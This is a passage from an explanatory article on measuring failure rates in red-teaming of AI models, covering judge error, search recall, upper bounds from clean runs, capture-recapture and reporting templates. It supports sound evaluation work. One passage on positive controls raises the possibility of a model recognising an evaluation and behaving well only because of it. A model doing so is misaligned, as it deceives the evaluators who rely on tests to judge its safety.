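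Noumi and colleagues also describe an error in the opposite direction. When an error or a content filter makes an answer impossible to score, testing software often records it as a failed attack. They argue that the attack was working in a disproportionate share of these cases. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting these cases separately. If 8 of the 400 scenarios in the example had no usable result, the observed rate would be between 3% and 5%.

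### Borrowed error rates

Measuring s and f takes human labels, so it is tempting to measure them once and reuse them. The counts that Wan and colleagues report show what can happen. On Llama-2, the HarmBench classifier recognised 17 of 22 successes and wrongly counted 6 other answers, so s was 77% and f was 1.2%. On Llama-3 it reported a success rate of 1.9%. Applying the Llama-2 error rates to that figure gives

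(1.9% − 1.2%)/(77% − 1.2%) ≈ 0.9%.

The hand count for Llama-3 was 5.0%, so the correction made a bad estimate worse. On Llama-3, the classifier had missed 16 of the 26 successes, mostly answers to requests for misinformation, and had produced no false positives.

Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* why such errors can grow so large. The formula divides by s − f, which measures how well the judge separates failures from everything else. If f is off by one percentage point, a low corrected rate moves by about 1.6 points when s − f is 0.62, but by about 10 points when it is 0.1. In a case study with biology exam questions, one judge's s − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates from only one of them could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

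A confidence interval helps only if it includes the uncertainty in s and f, as the one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does. Such an interval still can't account for error rates that come from the wrong model.

A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the same system's answers. Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it flags 7% and people flag 5%. The judge was 2 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 answers is 4%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method stayed reliable even with weak judges. But the method works poorly for very rare failures, because a random sample of 500 may contain none. It also corrects only the judge's errors, so the evaluator still has to allow for failures that the search never triggered.

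### When the search finds nothing

Dividing zero by the recall gives zero, which is not a sensible estimate of the failure rate. The evaluator can still calculate an upper bound by combining recall with the rule of three. Each scenario produces a reported failure with probability r·θ. If n independent scenarios produce none, the rule puts r·θ at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence, and therefore

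θ ≤ 3/(n·r).

With n = 400 and r = 0.7, the bound is 3/280, or about 1.1%, compared with 0.75% for a search that finds everything. The bound rises to 1.6% if recall is 46%, the low end of its range, and to 2.5% if recall is 30%.

This bound is for the larger set from which the evaluator drew the scenarios. The bound for the 400 scenarios themselves is tighter. If K of them can fail and the search misses each failure with probability 0.3, it misses all K with probability 0.3ᴷ. That is 9% for K = 2 and 2.7% for K = 3, so at 95% confidence no more than two of the 400 can fail. This holds only if the search misses each failure independently. If all the failures are of one kind that the search can't trigger, it will miss all of them, however many there are.

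The ordering assistant's automated check is a real example of a check with no recall. In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects. The developers had set the check to use only crashes and a few fixed rules. A language model also scored the quality of each conversation and often described the defects in its notes, but the check ignored those scores. As r approaches zero, the upper bound 3/(n·r) grows without limit, so a clean result from that check put no bound on the rate of such defects, and running it on a million conversations would not have changed that.

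### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator is deciding between two possibilities: a model produces harmful output for 1 in 1,000 prompts, or for half as many. The weight of a clean result is the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]ⁿ.

For 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, each compared with a rate half as high.

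| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result from 520 prompts | Factor by which it cuts the odds of this rate | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

A clean run of 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the same test 59% of the time. Kaur still considers benchmarks useful for more common harms, since a clean run of this size is strong evidence against a rate of about 1 in 100. Even a run with one harmful output would favour a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100, because the higher rate would produce about five. For rates below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean run of 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds of a given rate against one half as high.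 Kaur argues that for harms that might be this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is dangerous, a search that finds no failures has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and about 92,000 for 1 in 10,000.

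#### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

These figures are for fixed prompts. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because a tester who starts with an approach that can't work may see every probe fail. Each further trial starts over with another tester or a new random seed, without the earlier notes.

One trial of this kind can still carry a lot of weight. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign produces harmful output from a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

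(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In an invented example with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the factor for one clean campaign is 1/9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the factor is only 2/3, and five clean campaigns carry slightly less weight than one in the first example. An attack with a high success rate therefore isn't necessarily a good test. If it succeeds about as often against acceptable models as against unacceptable ones, its occasional failure is weak evidence that a model is acceptable.

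The value of q₁ has to come from positive controls, which are models already known to be dangerous. If 14 of 20 campaigns against such models succeed and campaigns never raise false alarms, the factor is 0.3. An evaluator who gave a new model a 20% chance of being dangerous would lower that to 7% after one clean campaign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly suggested in early 2025 that every red-team exercise meant to test a model's safeguards should include a version of the model without them. If the testers can't get forbidden answers even from that version, their failure against the protected one isn't evidence about the safeguards.

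Kaur acknowledges a weakness in positive controls. If the model under test recognises an evaluation and behaves well because of it, while the reference model does not, the q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high for the model under test. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because it requires a model that the evaluator already knows to be acceptable.

### Estimating recall from the overlap of two searches

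Capture–recapture works without planted failures. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. For AI testing, two teams search the same scenarios independently, and the evaluator counts the failures both found.

Suppose team A finds 30 failing scenarios, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of A's 30 failures, so its recall on those is 40%. If its recall is the same for all failures, its 24 finds are 40% of the total, which is therefore

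30 × 24/12 = 60.

The teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures between them, so about 18 of the estimated 60 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because only 12 failures were found by both teams. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 49 to 84 failures in total, which leaves between about 7 and 42 unfound.

The calculation assumes that a failure A found was no more likely than any other to turn up in B's search. This assumption fails when the teams use similar methods. For example, the true number might be 100, with 60 failures that are fairly easy to find and 40 that need a trick neither team knows. If team A finds half of the easy ones and team B finds 40% of them, the expected counts are the same as above, with 30 found by A, 24 by B and 12 by both. The estimate is again 60 because the overlap gives no evidence of the 40 harder failures, but 58 failures remain unfound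 instead of 18.

The estimate can be too high as well as too low. If the teams divide the work, with one trying emails and the other trying web pages, they will find few of the same failures, which inflates the estimate. The same happens if the evaluator doesn't notice that two differently worded reports describe one failure. Counting failing scenarios instead of individual reports mostly avoids this second problem.

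Zhang and colleagues report that two people independently read 80 of the ordering assistant's conversations. One flagged defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 15 × 9/8 ≈ 17 defective conversations in total. Together the readers flagged 16, which suggests that they missed almost none. But the less thorough reader caught only 8 of the other's 15. Both also used the same transcripts and the same list of defect types, so both would have missed any problem that the transcripts don't show or the list doesn't mention.

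For this reason, capture–recapture is best treated as an estimate of what more searching of the same kind would find. If it implies many unfound failures, the search was clearly inadequate. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the search was thorough, as with the related formulas in fuzzing. Choosing teams with very different methods, such as human testers and an automated gradient-based attack, makes shared blind spots less likely.

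### Is a corrected figure better than none?

An evaluator could reasonably publish only the uncorrected count of confirmed failures, which is at least a valid lower bound. The main reason not to correct it is that recall is so uneven.

No search has a single recall. In the example, suppose 10 of the 20 planted failures were jailbreaks and 10 were prompt injections, and the search found 9 and 5 of them. The average is 70%, but the right correction depends on which failures it found in the real test:

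| Natural failures found | Correction by type | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 jailbreaks, 2 injections | 10/0.9 + 2/0.5 = 15.1 | 3.8% |
| 6 of each | 6/0.9 + 6/0.5 = 18.7 | 4.7% |
| 2 jailbreaks, 10 injections | 2/0.9 + 10/0.5 = 22.2 | 5.6% |

Correcting each type separately solves this part of the problem, although each recall estimate now comes from only ten planted failures. It doesn't account for types the search never covers. Noumi and colleagues point out that overall recall can't exceed the share of failures that belong to the covered types, however well the search finds those. If the search covers types that make up 80% of all failures and finds 70% of those, its recall is 56% and the corrected rate is 5.4%. The share covered is usually a guess, and in the ordering assistant, half of the 30 recurring problems were of kinds the scoring system had no category for.

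Planted failures may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and there is evidence from language models for both. Planting more failures can't settle this, so the evaluator can only state a range of recall that seems plausible and show the failure rates it implies, for instance 3.4% if recall is 88% and 10% if it is 30%.

Because that range is wide, a single corrected figure can give false precision. A reader who sees "4.3%" will probably trust it more than an estimate based on 20 planted failures deserves. But using the uncorrected 3% as an estimate of the true rate assumes 100% recall, which the evaluator knows is wrong because the search missed 6 of the 20 planted failures. Reporting the confirmed count as a lower bound and the corrected figures as a range keeps observed failures separate from estimated ones.

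The correction is least useful for comparing two systems. If system A has an observed failure rate of 3% and system B has 2%, B may still be less safe, because recall of 70% on A and 40% on B would make the corrected rates 4.3% and 5%. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes the same point about judges, whose error rates must be equal for both systems for the comparison to be valid. An evaluator who can't measure recall and judge error on each system has little basis for ranking them.

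### What evaluators should report

Official guidance so far gives little help with any of this because it deals mainly with benchmarks. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, excludes red-team testing, safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton's comments, the draft concentrates on measuring capabilities but adds that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, shows how to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores with statistical models. This helps with the sampling error in a failure rate, but the report doesn't show how to measure a search's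 recall.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates some quantity, which evaluators should define before measuring it. The definition has to say what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how single attempts combine into a rate. The way attempts are combined can greatly change the result. The Stanford chapter cites their finding that sampling 50 answers to each plain request, with no jailbreak but with very random word choice, produced at least one success for 83% of requests on Llama 2 7B, which is about as high as the rate for some elaborate attacks.

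Wan and colleagues found that 23 of 76 papers on red-teaming did not define harm. They recommend that papers state their definition, check the judge against a small labelled sample, and report the judge's version, prompt and cutoff.

Kaur's template for reporting a clean result includes the unit of a trial, the number of independent trials, the correlation among prompts, and the rates at which the method succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models. She shows why the unit matters with Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which gave 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, although the company had sampled five answers to each prompt. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine public reports by AI developers, she found only one result with both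 an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. None of the nine reports described how the trials were correlated.

A report of this kind on the 400-scenario search could contain the following entries. The budget and the judge's error figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One scenario, counted as failed if any attempt succeeds |
| Budget | 800 attempts per scenario by one automated attack, adapted to the defence |
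| Confirmed failures | 12 of 400 (3%), all checked by hand |
| No usable result | 8 of 400, reported separately |
| Judge | Version, prompt and cutoff; recognised 45 of 50 hand-labelled failures from this system |
| Recall on planted failures, judge included | 9 of 10 jailbreaks, 5 of 10 prompt injections |
| Types not covered | Attacks spread over several conversations |
| Corrected rate | 3.4–6.6% if natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones; 10% if recall is 30% |

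The recall entry already includes the judge's misses, so the evaluator should not also divide by the judge's 90%. The evaluator has most of the other entries at the end of any test. Only the planted failures and the hand-labelled sample require extra work, and without them a reader can't tell whether 3% is close to the true rate or a small fraction of it.
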